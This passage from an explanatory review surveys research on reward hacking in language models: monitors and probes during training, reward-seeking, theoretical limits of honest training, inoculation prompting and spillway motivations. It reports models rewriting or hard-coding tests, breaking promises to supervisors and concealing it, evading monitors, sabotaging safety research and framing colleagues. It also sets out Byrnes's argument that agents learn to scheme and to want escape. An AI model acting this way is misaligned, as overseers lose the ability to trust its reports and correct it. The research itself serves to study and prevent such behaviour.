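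An alternative, which the researchers call screening, is to drop flagged answers from training, so that hacks are neither rewarded nor penalised. Even with perfect labels, 4 of 10 runs ended in hacking. The labels counted an answer as a hack only if it replaced the tests and its solution was wrong. Some correct answers also replaced the tests, and these stayed in the training data and earned the full reward. The model therefore kept learning to replace the tests, which later led to real hacks. A monitor that flagged every attempt to replace the tests would have removed these answers, so Jiang and colleagues' distinction between attempts and successes applies here too.

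### Easier problems and improved designs

Making the problems easier reduced hacking even without a monitor. At the start of training, the model solved about 20% of the problems in the standard set and 49% in an easier set of the same size. The model hacked in all unmonitored runs on the standard set and in 60% of those on the easier set. Hacking also started about 70 steps later on average on the easier set. On the same test problems, models trained on the easier set had a solve rate 4 percentage points higher than those trained on the standard set. Doubling the length of training on the easier set barely changed the results, so the easier problems did not merely delay hacking.

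This makes sense for a method that compares answers with each other. If no honest answer to a problem succeeds, a hack scores far above the group's average, and training reinforces it strongly. If half of the honest answers succeed, the hack earns no more than the successful ones, and training reinforces correct answers alongside it. Easier problems also lower the detection rate that developers need from a monitor. With the penalty of 1 from the earlier example, raising the success rate from 20% to 49% lowers the required detection rate from 60% to 38%.

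Wong and colleagues combined these lessons for the medical and biography tasks. They used easier problems, made the monitors more sensitive and replaced the judge with a stronger one. With the probe, they screened answers instead of penalising them. The table shows the percentage-point change in the hacking rate compared with unmonitored training.

| Task | Improved probe | Improved judge |
|---|---|---|
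| Medical questions | −22.4 | −23.2 |
| Biographies | −9 | −86.2 |

On the medical questions, both designs reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the flaw in the reward. The probe version lowered performance by 1.2 points, while the judge version did not lower it. The probe achieved this with a very cautious threshold, which in tests on separate data caught 75% of the agreeable wrong answers but also flagged 48% of the other answers.

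On the biographies, the original judge made no difference, but the improved one suppressed the hack completely. The probe largely failed, catching only about 30% of the hacks that emerged during training, although it had caught 68% of hacks in advance.

The improved judge did not fully undo the harm from the flawed reward. A fact-checker confirmed 23% of the claims in biographies written before training, 11% after unmonitored training and 32% with the improved judge, but 49% when the reward had no flaw. The main performance measure, which added up the scores for accuracy, quality and number of facts, was higher for the models that invented facts (1.46) than for those trained with the improved judge (1.25), so it would have hidden this problem. Wong and colleagues conclude that monitoring during training can't replace careful design of the task and its reward. They tested a single small model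 that answered without reasoning first, on flaws that they had chosen themselves.

### Doing without a detector in training

Some penalties don't require anyone to detect hacks. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* moves the usual KL penalty from a model's answers to its predictions of the words in the prompt, so the answers themselves aren't penalized. On three tasks, hacking stayed below 3%, compared with up to 100% under standard training, and the models were at least as accurate. The proposed explanation is that learning to hack also changes how a model represents the task internally, and the penalty limits that change. Because the method doesn't classify answers as honest or not, training can't reinforce hacks that a classifier missed. The penalty could still hinder a model that has good reason to change how it represents a task.

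Developers can also keep the detector out of training and use it only when the model is deployed. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) identified a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes hacking from declining to hack in Qwen3.5-27B. Their method weakens this pattern whenever it exceeds a threshold. This reduced hacking significantly with little loss of ability, and because the model never trained against the detector, training could not make the detector less reliable. But the intervention doesn't change the model's weights, so any tendency to hack that the model learned in training returns once the intervention is off.

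## Reward itself as the proxy goal

The remedies so far work best when pursuing the proxy goal makes the agent lose some reward, as when the mouse runs to an empty corner or a monitor catches a model rewriting its tests. An agent whose goal is the reward itself need not lose any. It goes to the cheese if that brings reward, and it rewrites the tests unless it expects the monitor to catch it.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. By this definition, a model can earn a lot of reward without seeking it. The CoinRun agent that always ran to the right earned full reward in training, but nothing suggests that its network represented reward. The grader can be a reward model during training, a scoring program in a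 test or a monitor in everyday use. A model may seek reward when it writes code but not when it chats. It may also pursue the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Both kinds of reward-seeking lead to the same behaviour while the model is being graded.

If developers start to penalise a model for breaking promises in order to finish its tasks, a model that cares about what its developers want will stop, and so will a reward-seeker. But training may have changed only the reward-seeker's belief about what this grader checks. A reward-seeker that misjudges the grader loses reward, but the resulting update can teach it to predict the grader better.

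More varied training situations don't train out reward-seeking, because a reward-seeker that predicts the grader correctly earns full reward in all of them. It can behave differently from a model with the intended goal when nobody is grading, but then there is no training signal. It can also behave differently when the grader is wrong, but then the training signal favours the reward-seeker.

### When every evaluation is correct

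Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that training can't guarantee an honest agent even if the grader never errs during training. They study an agent that answers questions about things its developers can't observe directly. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it gives what the agent considers most probable. An "evaluation simulator" instead gives the answer that the evaluator considers most probable.

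In one example, an agent learns to judge whether code is correct from labels supplied by a human engineer. If every training label is right, an honest agent and an evaluation simulator give the same answers and earn the same reward. Later, the agent examines code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find. The honest agent reports the flaw, while the simulator calls the code correct because the engineer would.

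The theorem generalises this example. It assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in the training situations but does make some elsewhere, and that the training method could produce any agent that performs optimally in training. The method may then produce the simulator, because both agents are optimal in training.

A second theorem covers an evaluator that makes mistakes during training. If the agent can learn to predict these mistakes, every agent that earns the highest possible reward is an evaluation simulator. Suppose the engineer wrongly approves 1% of the code. An agent that always knows and reports the truth matches 99% of the labels, while the simulator matches them all, so training favours the simulator.

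When the evaluations are all correct, the impossibility result only rules out certainty. It doesn't establish how likely the simulator is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem about rare distinguishing levels has the same gap, because neither result accounts for the inductive bias of training. The impossibility result also doesn't cover methods that favour honest agents for some other reason or that examine more than their behaviour. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same set of variables, which may not hold for very advanced systems.

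An evaluation simulator only has to answer as the evaluator would, perhaps out of habit, so it doesn't need to have reward as a goal. Researchers disagree about the separate question of whether training produces agents that think about reward and pursue it.

### Does reward become the goal?

Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* imagines someone who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot wasn't thinking about the button, the press can't strengthen thoughts about it. Expecting the robot to care about the button would then be like expecting it to care about the blue walls of the room. Turner argues that reward can become an agent's goal, but that this happens most directly when the agent is already acting for the sake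 of reward.

Training selects agents that earn high reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward, and that selecting for something needn't produce agents that want it, as evolution shows. A capable robot that cares about tidying would even have a reason not to press its own reward button, since doing so could turn it into a robot that no longer tidies.

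This argument is only about "reward optimizers", which Turner defines as agents that reliably prefer reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. The essay covers policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. Turner acknowledges that training on many different tasks might strengthen reward-focused thinking in all of them, while each task strengthens its own habits only locally. Turner also had not analysed what happens when training starts from a language model.

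The second complication has become important because language models read about reward and reinforcement learning before their own reinforcement learning begins. They can therefore already think about reward, and training can strengthen those thoughts. Turner has since withdrawn the argument that agents learn about reward too late for it to become their main goal, and now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022.

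But in a later essay, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner still denies that ordinary reward hacking is evidence that models pursue reward itself. A model that hard-codes the answers to a test has found an unintended solution, which doesn't show that it values the reward signal. One reader objects that an AI told to minimise a program's running time overwrote the timer to return zero, which looks much more like an attack on the measurement. According to the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, the writer Gwern disagrees with Turner more broadly and holds that reward is the target for a wide range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

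Part of the disagreement is about definitions. To call a model reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues require only that its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour. A model could meet that standard and still not pursue a reward available without doing the task. Evidence of reward-seeking in their sense therefore doesn't refute Turner, although it shows that a model can learn more than task-specific habits.

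### Motivations that earn the same reward

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) offers a way to compare these possibilities. It treats a motivation as something inside a model that promotes actions predicted to bring about a certain result. Reinforcement learning gives a motivation more influence if the actions it promotes earn reward. To predict which motivations will gain influence, one can draw a causal diagram and find each motivation's target result in it.

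Their example is a programming agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. The agent's actions affect both. The reward determines which motivations still have influence when the developers deploy the model, and that influence has further consequences. In this diagram, three kinds of motivation can earn the maximum reward.

Fitness-seekers pursue the reward or something causally close to it, such as influence over the deployed model. Schemers, the subject of Carlsmith's argument, earn reward only as a means to a goal beyond deployment. The third kind, which Mallen and Shlegeris call a kludge, is a mixture of narrower drives, which might include passing tests, even faulty ones, and pleasing the reward model. If its drives are weighted the right way, a kludge earns as much reward as the other two kinds.

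The three kinds of model can behave very differently after deployment. A schemer will probably try to gain power. A fitness-seeker may keep doing whatever it thinks would earn reward, in case it is still in training. A model with a mixture of drives will act according to the particular drives it has, and may continue to behave as it did in training. Training often puts the motivation that developers want at a disadvantage, because a model that cares about correct code loses reward whenever a test is wrong.

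Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes one kind of fitness-seeker that cares only about the rewards that follow its current action, and another that wants influence in deployment even if it gets less reward as a result. The paper doesn't count rote habits, such as hard-coding the answers to faulty tests, as fitness-seeking. Developers could try to expose a plain reward-seeker by credibly offering it a high reward for harmful behaviour. It would accept, even if it knew that the developers would then try to train this tendency away. An agent that wanted influence in deployment would refuse. Such checks therefore expose plain reward-seekers but may favour agents that hide their motives.

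Several motivations can earn the maximum reward, so which one a model ends up with also depends on what Mallen and Shlegeris call priors. These include habits the model has learned from text and considerations of simplicity, speed and the number of possible goals. Mallen and Shlegeris also don't expect training to reach the maximum reward. Many current models probably finish training without trying some of the hacks that would have earned reward, so training never reinforces those hacks.

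Mallen later clarified that the model leaves out some important influences. The most important may be reflection, since an AI that thinks about its own goals could change them in ways that reward doesn't explain. Mallen also expects AI systems that share memories to develop motivations through something like human culture. He stresses that reward hacking alone doesn't reveal which motivation caused it. This matters because a more capable reward-seeker would look for entirely new ways to get reward, whereas an AI with a mixture of drives tuned to the training tasks probably wouldn't.

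### The advantage of starting first

If two motivations earn exactly the same reward, the one that is more common at the start tends to win. Geodesic Research's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) shows why. Each motivation has a score, and a softmax turns the scores into the probabilities that each one drives a given attempt. The average policy-gradient update changes the score of motivation i in proportion to

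p_i · (R_i − average reward)

where p_i is the motivation's current probability and R_i is the reward it earns on average. With equal rewards, the bracket is the same for both motivations, so the more common one gets the larger update. This increases its lead, and its next update is larger still.

Suppose an intended motivation initially drives 6% of a model's attempts and reward-seeking drives 4%. Both always succeed, and the other 90% of attempts always fail. By the time the model succeeds in 99% of attempts, the intended motivation drives about 91% of them and reward-seeking about 8%. If the starting shares are reversed, the final shares are reversed too. The success rate follows the same curve in both runs, so nobody could use the training results to distinguish them.

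Real training uses a limited number of sampled attempts, so luck in the first few updates can decide which motivation takes over. The initial lead also offers less protection if reward-seeking earns more reward, for example by finding hacks. In this model, enough training always leads to the option with the highest reward, but a strong initial lead can delay this for a long time.

### How many environments it takes

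A second toy model asks when reward-seeking can spread if it is very rare at first. *Physics of RL* (2026) divides a model's attempts into those in which it reasons about reward and those in which it doesn't. Its expected reward in one environment, meaning one type of training task, is

p · s + (1 − p) · l

Here p is the probability that the model reasons about reward, and s is the average reward it earns when it does. The local skill, l, is the average reward it earns otherwise, using habits that suit this environment. Each of the three numbers comes from an adjustable score, which a sigmoid function converts into a value between 0 and 1. With equal learning rates, gradient ascent changes the scores at these speeds:

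- for p: p(1 − p)(s − l)
- for s: p · s(1 − s)
- for l: (1 − p) · l(1 − l)

Suppose that the model reasons about reward in one attempt in a thousand, and that this doubles its reward from 0.4 to 0.8.

| Quantity | Starting value | Initial speed of its score |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of reward-seeking, p | 0.001 | 0.0004 |
| Reward-seeking skill, s | 0.8 | 0.00016 |
| Local skill, l | 0.4 | 0.24 |

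The score for the local skill rises 600 times as fast as the score for reward-seeking. Reasoning about reward works much better, but the model does it so rarely that training has little to reinforce. By the time the local skill has reached 0.8, the probability of reward-seeking is still close to 0.1%. Reasoning about reward then no longer gives an advantage, so training stops favouring it.

Training in many environments can change this. Suppose that what the model learns about when to reason about reward carries over fully to every other environment, while local skills don't carry over at all. With 600 environments each contributing 0.0004 to the shared tendency, the total is 0.24, and reward-seeking initially spreads as fast as each local skill improves. If reward-seeking were ten times rarer at first, this would take 6,000 environments. Even then, local skills will eventually overtake reward-seeking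 unless the reward-seeking skill keeps improving too.

The reversal depends on reward-seeking carrying over better than local skills. If both carried over equally well between identical environments, everything would speed up by the same factor and the ratio would stay at 600. In simulations with differing environments, greater variety also favoured reward-seeking, provided that reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and carried over at least as well as the local skills.

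This result is awkward for developers because varied training is the standard remedy for other proxy goals. But the model behind it makes strong assumptions. It assumes that every attempt falls into one of two categories, that the effects of different environments add up, and that better local skills don't help a model that reasons about reward. *Physics of RL* calls the last assumption unrealistic, and dropping it would make reward-seeking spread more easily.

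However, a reader objected that the model includes no penalty for reasoning about reward. If a reward-seeker still needs the specific skill for each task, the extra reasoning may not be worthwhile. Other general skills, such as arithmetic, also carry over between tasks without involving reward. Nobody has yet measured these quantities in a language model, so the figure of 600 illustrates the mechanism and doesn't predict when a real model would become a reward-seeker.

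### Changing what a model believes about its grader

If reward-seeking looks the same as the intended behaviour in training, researchers need another way to measure it, such as reading the model's reasoning. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested two unfinished versions of o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two versions wrote about the grader in 30–32% of cases and took an action aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

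But written reasoning is an incomplete guide because a model can act on a belief without stating it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though the prompt hadn't mentioned grading and the model didn't write about it. Telling a model in the prompt what the grader wants isn't reliable either. When the grader's stated preferences conflicted with those of users, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code that users would prefer.

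Højmark and colleagues instead changed what the models believed by training them on invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, that described a fictional world as fact. The documents stated what various people or institutions prefer but never described how AI models behave, so the models had no behaviour to copy.

The researchers first tried changing a model's beliefs about only one party at a time, which failed. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, and when it learned that EU law required a certain programming style, it concluded that the leadership must want that style too. Similarly, a model that adopts a style because the grader likes it might believe that users like it too.

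To avoid this problem, they set two parties against each other. They trained one copy of a model to believe that the grader prefers Python's compact list notation while users prefer explicit loops. They trained a second copy to believe the reverse. If R is the share of programs that use the compact notation, the measure is

R(grader wants it, users don't) − R(users want it, grader doesn't)

The result is positive when the model sides with the grader and negative when it sides with users. There were roughly 4,600 documents about each party. For most comparisons, the researchers converted the shares to log-odds, because a share that is already near 0% or 100% can't move much further.

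They checked the method on three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. The grader-pleasing model, for instance, used the compact notation 81 percentage points more often when it was the grader's preference rather than the users'. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader. The method may therefore be better at detecting changes in a model than at identifying which party it favours most.

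### What happened during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in training. The checkpoints came from a reinforcement learning run that was meant to make o3 more capable and included no safety training. For each checkpoint, they trained 36 copies with different beliefs about quotation marks, list notation and error handling, and tested the copies on 14 sets of programming tasks.

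On average, the later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly, whether the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. Their preferences changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, which makes it less likely that they had simply become better at absorbing the documents. The shift toward the grader was clear on short Python tasks and in a test about broken promises, but the evidence was mixed on two other main sets of tasks.

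Style preferences are harmless, so the researchers also set honesty against finishing the task. In the main test, a model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it can't complete its programming task without that tool. One copy of each checkpoint believed that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other believed the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise. The last column, calculated from these percentages, compares the odds of breaking it under the two beliefs.

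| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

A model that followed the leadership's wishes would have shown the opposite pattern. In one run, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It reasoned that graders usually check whether the tests pass. It then made the promise and broke it without telling the user. The researchers picked this example because it was striking, but each percentage comes from about 300 runs.

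The late checkpoint broke promises about as often before it had seen any documents, so the 87% doesn't mean that the documents taught it to break them. The belief that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour. Both beliefs made the early checkpoint break fewer promises than before, perhaps because all the documents discussed honesty, which drew attention to it. The difference between the rates under the two beliefs is therefore more informative than either rate alone. This difference was also small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one in a second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify figures in regulatory reports.

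These results show that a model can become much more sensitive to its beliefs about the grader during ordinary capability training. They don't establish how often the finished o3 broke promises, because OpenAI trained that model further. They also come from a single training run of one family of models, and nearly all the tasks were short. A larger gap doesn't show whether a model pursues approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

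### After training that rewards hacking

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks, rewarding them for passing the tests. Both models had learned to edit the test files. If that had been all they learned, their choice between compact notation and loops should not have depended on the grader's preference, since the invented documents never mentioned editing tests.

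The table gives the average gap in favour of the grader on short Python tasks. It covers list notation only and averages over conflicts with users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law.

| Model | Before hacking training | After hacking training |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

Both models became more sensitive to the grader's preferences, but to very different degrees. Redwood had independently reported that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster and reasoned about it more explicitly. The documents may also have suited Kimi less well because they described OpenAI's grader and leadership, and another company developed Kimi. The gap also grew on most of the other tasks. The main exception was Kimi on the broken-promises test, where the estimates were very uncertain.

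A small or unmeasurable gap is difficult to interpret because the model might not seek reward, or the documents might not have worked. The researchers revised their documents and training method many times before they got reliable results, and models often failed to recall the new beliefs in more complex tasks. Training on the documents could also have changed the models in other ways, and the researchers didn't compare the original and altered models on a broad range of unrelated prompts.

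The measurement works only if a model accepts the invented facts and acts on them. Højmark and colleagues found no clear case of a model doubting the facts during these tests, but they warn that a more advanced model might notice that someone had altered its beliefs and hide its real preferences.

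## Remedies beyond rewarding outward behaviour

A model that hides its preferences during a test is an extreme case of a problem that the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes sees in almost every reward function in use. These functions depend only on an agent's visible actions and their effects in the world, so in practice a penalty for stealing is a penalty for getting caught. Byrnes expects such rewards to turn capable agents into schemers.

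### Learning not to get caught

His argument has four steps:

1. An agent learns to avoid a forbidden action by sometimes trying it and losing reward. No detector catches every violation, especially in borderline cases.
2. The rewards therefore favour "follow the rules" inconsistently, but favour "follow the rules unless you can get away with it" every time.
3. Training gradually shifts the agent towards the second motive. Flattery shades into manipulation, and leaving out a detail that was barely worth mentioning shades into covering one's tracks.
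4. An agent that can plan will recognise that a copy of itself outside its developers' control would help with almost any goal. If it wants to write an excellent scientific paper, for example, the copy could run extra experiments and hire ghostwriters. The agent would therefore like to release such a copy if it were sure of not getting caught.

The first two steps fit the experiments with monitors, in which undetected hacks became more common. The last step is the most speculative. Byrnes concedes that training rarely finds the best strategy, so an agent might never adopt this one. He is mainly concerned with future systems that plan as people do, and with language models only if most of their competence comes to depend on reinforcement learning instead of text. His claim also covers only what an agent would want, not whether it would ever get the opportunity to act on it.

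Developers could set traps, such as a fake chance to escape, and penalise agents that fall for them. Byrnes argues that this teaches an agent to recognise traps but doesn't stop it wanting to escape. A prisoner who has been punished for several escape attempts still wants to be free, and would leave if a riot opened the gates. Byrnes would still use traps, but only to check on an agent.

An agent may learn to break the rules when it can do so unnoticed, even though "follow the rules" is simpler because it needs no exception. Game-playing agents easily learn exceptions, such as that the ghosts in Pac-Man are dangerous except when they turn blue. The trade-off between regret and complexity also supports Byrnes here, because an agent that always follows the rules forgoes some reward whenever it could have broken them unnoticed.

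Critics have pressed Byrnes harder on two other points. One argues that AI assistants checking an agent's work only need to be good enough that the agent can't exploit them systematically. Byrnes grants that this could stop the gradual slide in step 3, but thinks the agent would still want to escape if it could. The same critic notes that training rewards an agent for what it does over a limited period, so a plot that succeeds after that period brings no reward. Byrnes answers that people plan far beyond anything they have been rewarded for, and gives the example of his ten-year-old's 30-year career plan. The critic concludes that scheming might happen but is far from certain, which seems closer to what the argument establishes.

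### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Byrnes's alternative, modelled on the human brain, is a reward that depends partly on what the agent is thinking. People feel a little pride when they imagine a friend admiring them, and he suspects that many do this thousands of times a day. Someone who would be ashamed of stealing can feel that shame with nobody around, so the penalty applies even when there is no risk of getting caught.

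Byrnes explains the mechanism using the example of a spider. Evolution could give the brain a circuit that detects a spider in view and makes the sight unpleasant. If the circuit responded only to the sight, closing one's eyes would bring relief, and the brain would learn that a hidden spider is nothing to worry about. He proposes that the brain also learns to predict when this circuit will fire, and that the prediction itself triggers the unpleasant feeling, so believing that a spider is nearby feels bad even when it is out of sight. He thinks compassion for a friend who is suffering far away works similarly.

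To copy this in a machine, developers would have to read the agent's thoughts well enough to reward or penalise them, and an ordinary reward function never receives that information. Penalties based on probes are a crude version, and they worked much better when the probe had been trained on the same kind of task. A reader of Byrnes's argument objected that an agent could learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity, and would again behave well only when it couldn't get away with misbehaving. Byrnes partly agrees, since rewards for curiosity also depend on an agent's internal state and he thinks they make the problem worse. He takes human social instincts as some evidence that a suitable reward exists, but nobody knows how to write it as a program.

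### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Inoculation prompting changes the training instructions and leaves the flawed training signal as it is. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained language models to imitate examples that contained both a useful skill and a bad habit. They added a request for the bad habit, such as an instruction to write code that passes only the visible test, to every training prompt and left it out at test time. Because the training prompts requested the habit, the model could learn it as a response to an unusual instruction, and training put less pressure on it to adopt the habit in general.

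Wichers and colleagues explain that a model which already misbehaves on request learns little from examples of that misbehaviour. For example, if a model chooses between two ways of answering, one step of imitation raises the score of the copied answer in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. This factor is 0.95 if the model cheats 5% of the time without the request, but only 0.1 if it cheats 90% of the time with the request.

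They tried the method in four settings:

| Task | Bad habit in the examples | Result of inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| Python problems | Hard-coding the expected answer | Fewer hacks and more correct solutions |
| Scoring restaurant reviews | High scores whenever a review mentions ambiance | The best prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy |
| Greatest common divisors | Agreeing with a user who is always right in training | Most prompts saying that the user is right reduced agreement with wrong answers |
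| Replies to Reddit posts | Abuse | Four of five prompts reduced harassment |

With two of the four written requests, the model did better on the programming task after training than before, even though every training example was a hack. Presumably it learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions without learning to hack. Irrelevant instructions, such as a ban on C#, worked much worse, so the benefit doesn't come merely from using different prompts in training and testing.

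Developers can partly predict which request will work. Requests that brought out the bad habit more strongly before training usually protected against it better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. But the effect of wording can be hard to predict. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery in the mathematics task, and replacing "behave" with "respond" made the request much less effective.

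The method requires a description of the unwanted behaviour but no detector for individual cases. This is an advantage over a penalty, although the method does not prevent habits that nobody anticipated. In preliminary experiments, longer training weakened the protection in two of the settings. Two of the six models also became more likely to misbehave when asked to. Wichers and colleagues tested the method only in imitation learning, whereas Khalifa and colleagues tried their permissive prompt in reinforcement learning.

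### Does learned hacking spread?

Anthropic has used inoculation prompting mainly to keep reward hacking from leading to wider misbehaviour. In 2025, its researchers reported that models which learned to hack programming tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated situations, for example by sabotaging safety research. This is a case of emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to many other kinds. Telling the models during training that hacking was acceptable largely prevented this wider misbehaviour, although they still learned to hack.

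Outsiders couldn't repeat the experiment on Anthropic's models or training tasks. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute therefore rebuilt it using four openly available models and programming problems with three planted loopholes. In one version, the prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. In another, the prompts didn't mention the loopholes, but the models had first trained on about 70,000 invented documents that described them.

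When the prompt described the loopholes, all four models learned to hack under most training settings. After training on the documents, both Olmo models reliably learned to hack, but the GPT-OSS models did not. Wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. The table covers the most misaligned runs of the first version and all the runs of the second in which a model learned to hack. One test gave the model a chance to interfere with a planned system for monitoring AI, and another let it frame a colleague to increase its own influence.

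| Model | Source of knowledge | Average over all tests | Interferes with monitoring | Frames a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 4.0–4.3% | 1–2% | 18% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 4.1% | 18% | 4% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 6.4% | 7% | 27% |
| Olmo 7B | Documents | 10.0–12.8% | 4–10% | 39–65% |
| Olmo 32B | Documents | 5.7–6.3% | 9–15% | 15–25% |

The documents alone had made two of the models more misaligned before any reinforcement learning. The increase in Olmo 7B was also hard to attribute to hacking, because a comparison model trained on the same problems without loopholes drifted in the same direction. The largest model, GPT-OSS 120B, showed little increase in the first version, and it even became less misaligned when Golechha and colleagues accidentally combined the documents with the prompts. Hacking clearly can spread, but these results give no reason to think it always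 does.

They also trained Olmo 7B with six instructions, ranging from a ban on hacking to a request for it, and found no clear benefit from inoculation. The highest rates of framing and interference came from runs with inoculation prompts. But this experiment had only one run per instruction, and hacking led to little misalignment under these training settings, so there was little for inoculation to prevent.

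In a more informative experiment, Jose and Stastny (2026, *Shallow Beliefs*) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that hacking was the way to pass. Models that learned to hack without inoculation became clearly more misaligned. Inoculated models hacked just as much but behaved about as well as models that had never learned to hack.

Jose and Stastny then asked whether giving a model the same message in advance would protect it in training that developers don't control. They wrote roughly 56,000 documents saying that hacking helps developers find and repair loopholes. The model seemed to believe this, since it defended the idea in debates and approved of its own hacks. But after reinforcement learning, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for hacking models that hadn't been trained on the documents.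 Other documents, which linked hacking to particular ethical views, did produce hacking models with those views. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can create a new association but can't reliably override an old one, such as the link between cheating and being a bad character.

### Triggers that remain

Inoculation can also leave the bad behaviour in place and tie it to particular prompts. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained models on insecure code, lies and a Hitler persona, with instructions that made this behaviour seem acceptable. The models passed the standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the training instructions, even if the prompt was harmless or had the opposite meaning. The problem was smaller, but did not disappear, when a model learned from answers it had written itself or when the examples included reasoning.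 Both conditions resemble the reinforcement learning that developers use.

Adding good examples to the training data had the same weakness. GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3%.

Another drawback of an inoculation prompt in plain English is that any user can type it. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, replaced it with an invented token, a unit of text outside the model's ordinary vocabulary. They gave the token a meaning by training it on about 1,000 pairs of answers, one with the bad trait and one without. They then used it as the inoculation prompt and deleted it before deployment. When a model trained on reckless sports advice was given the English prompt, it produced misaligned answers 32% of the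 time after ordinary inoculation and 0.1% of the time after inoculation with the token.

The token worked for reward hacking too, but failed for flattery and harassment. The token also hides the trait without removing it. When Africa and Holmes acted as attackers with access to the weights, they found strings that brought much of the trait back in two of three models. Most users don't have that access, so the method may still be useful for models that developers keep on their own servers.

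### A harmless outlet for reward-seeking

Inoculation works only if the model takes the prompt into account while it hacks. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* (2026) suggests that long training may teach a model to ignore the prompt, since hacking earns the reward either way. It proposes preparing a safer motive before reinforcement learning begins. This "spillway motivation" would safely channel the pressure that flawed rewards create, as a spillway carries excess water past a dam.

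The motive Redwood Research has in mind is a wish to score well on the current task, according to whatever scoring rule the developers describe. If hacking earns a reward, training would strengthen this wish rather than a worse motive, such as a desire for power. In deployment, the developers would tell the model that it will get the highest score whatever it does. This would satisfy the wish, and the model's other motives would guide its behaviour.

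The spillway method works only if the model believes what its developers tell it about its score and its motives stay stable. The model should also care only about scores that the developers have authorised. OpenAI describes a version of one of its models that was asked for a random odd number and answered 4, because stray text mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers. Anyone who can insert such text could steer a model like that. Unlike ordinary training, the method needs a trusted way to tell the model how its developers are scoring it and whether the score still depends on what it does.

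*Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* reports the first test. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on documents about PRISM-4, a fictional AI with this motive, and then on 200 examples of PRISM-4 hacking because its wish for a high score was unsatisfied. Next, they trained the model with reinforcement learning on 93 programming problems that each had one wrong test. Finally, they told the model that its score was guaranteed and gave it ten new problems.

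| Method | Hacking in the final test |
|---|---|
| Spillway | About 10% |
| Spillway without the 200 examples | About 100% |
| Best general inoculation prompt | About 50% |
| Inoculation prompt that names the hack | About 0% |

The comparison gives the spillway an advantage, because the models with inoculation prompts received no preparation before reinforcement learning. Readers also pointed out that the model may have learned to hack after one prompt and not after another, without acquiring any motivation that a guaranteed score could satisfy. There is some evidence for this, because the model hacked even easy problems with correct tests before its score was guaranteed, when an honest solution would have earned full marks. The 200 examples also showed the kind of hack that later training rewarded, and developers often won't know in advance which kind that will be.

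Jose and Stastny's result is another reason to doubt the spillway method, which also relies partly on documents to change what a model associates with hacking. Redwood Research lists several other risks. Score-seeking might displace the model's good motives, leaving none to guide it once its desire for a high score is satisfied. Some hacks might become reflexes that occur whether or not the model cares about its score. A satisfied model might also stop trying, and a model with a single, coherent desire for reward might scheme better than one with a collection of bad habits. These risks are worth accepting only if the likely alternative is a more dangerous motive.

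### Rewarding indifference to shutdown

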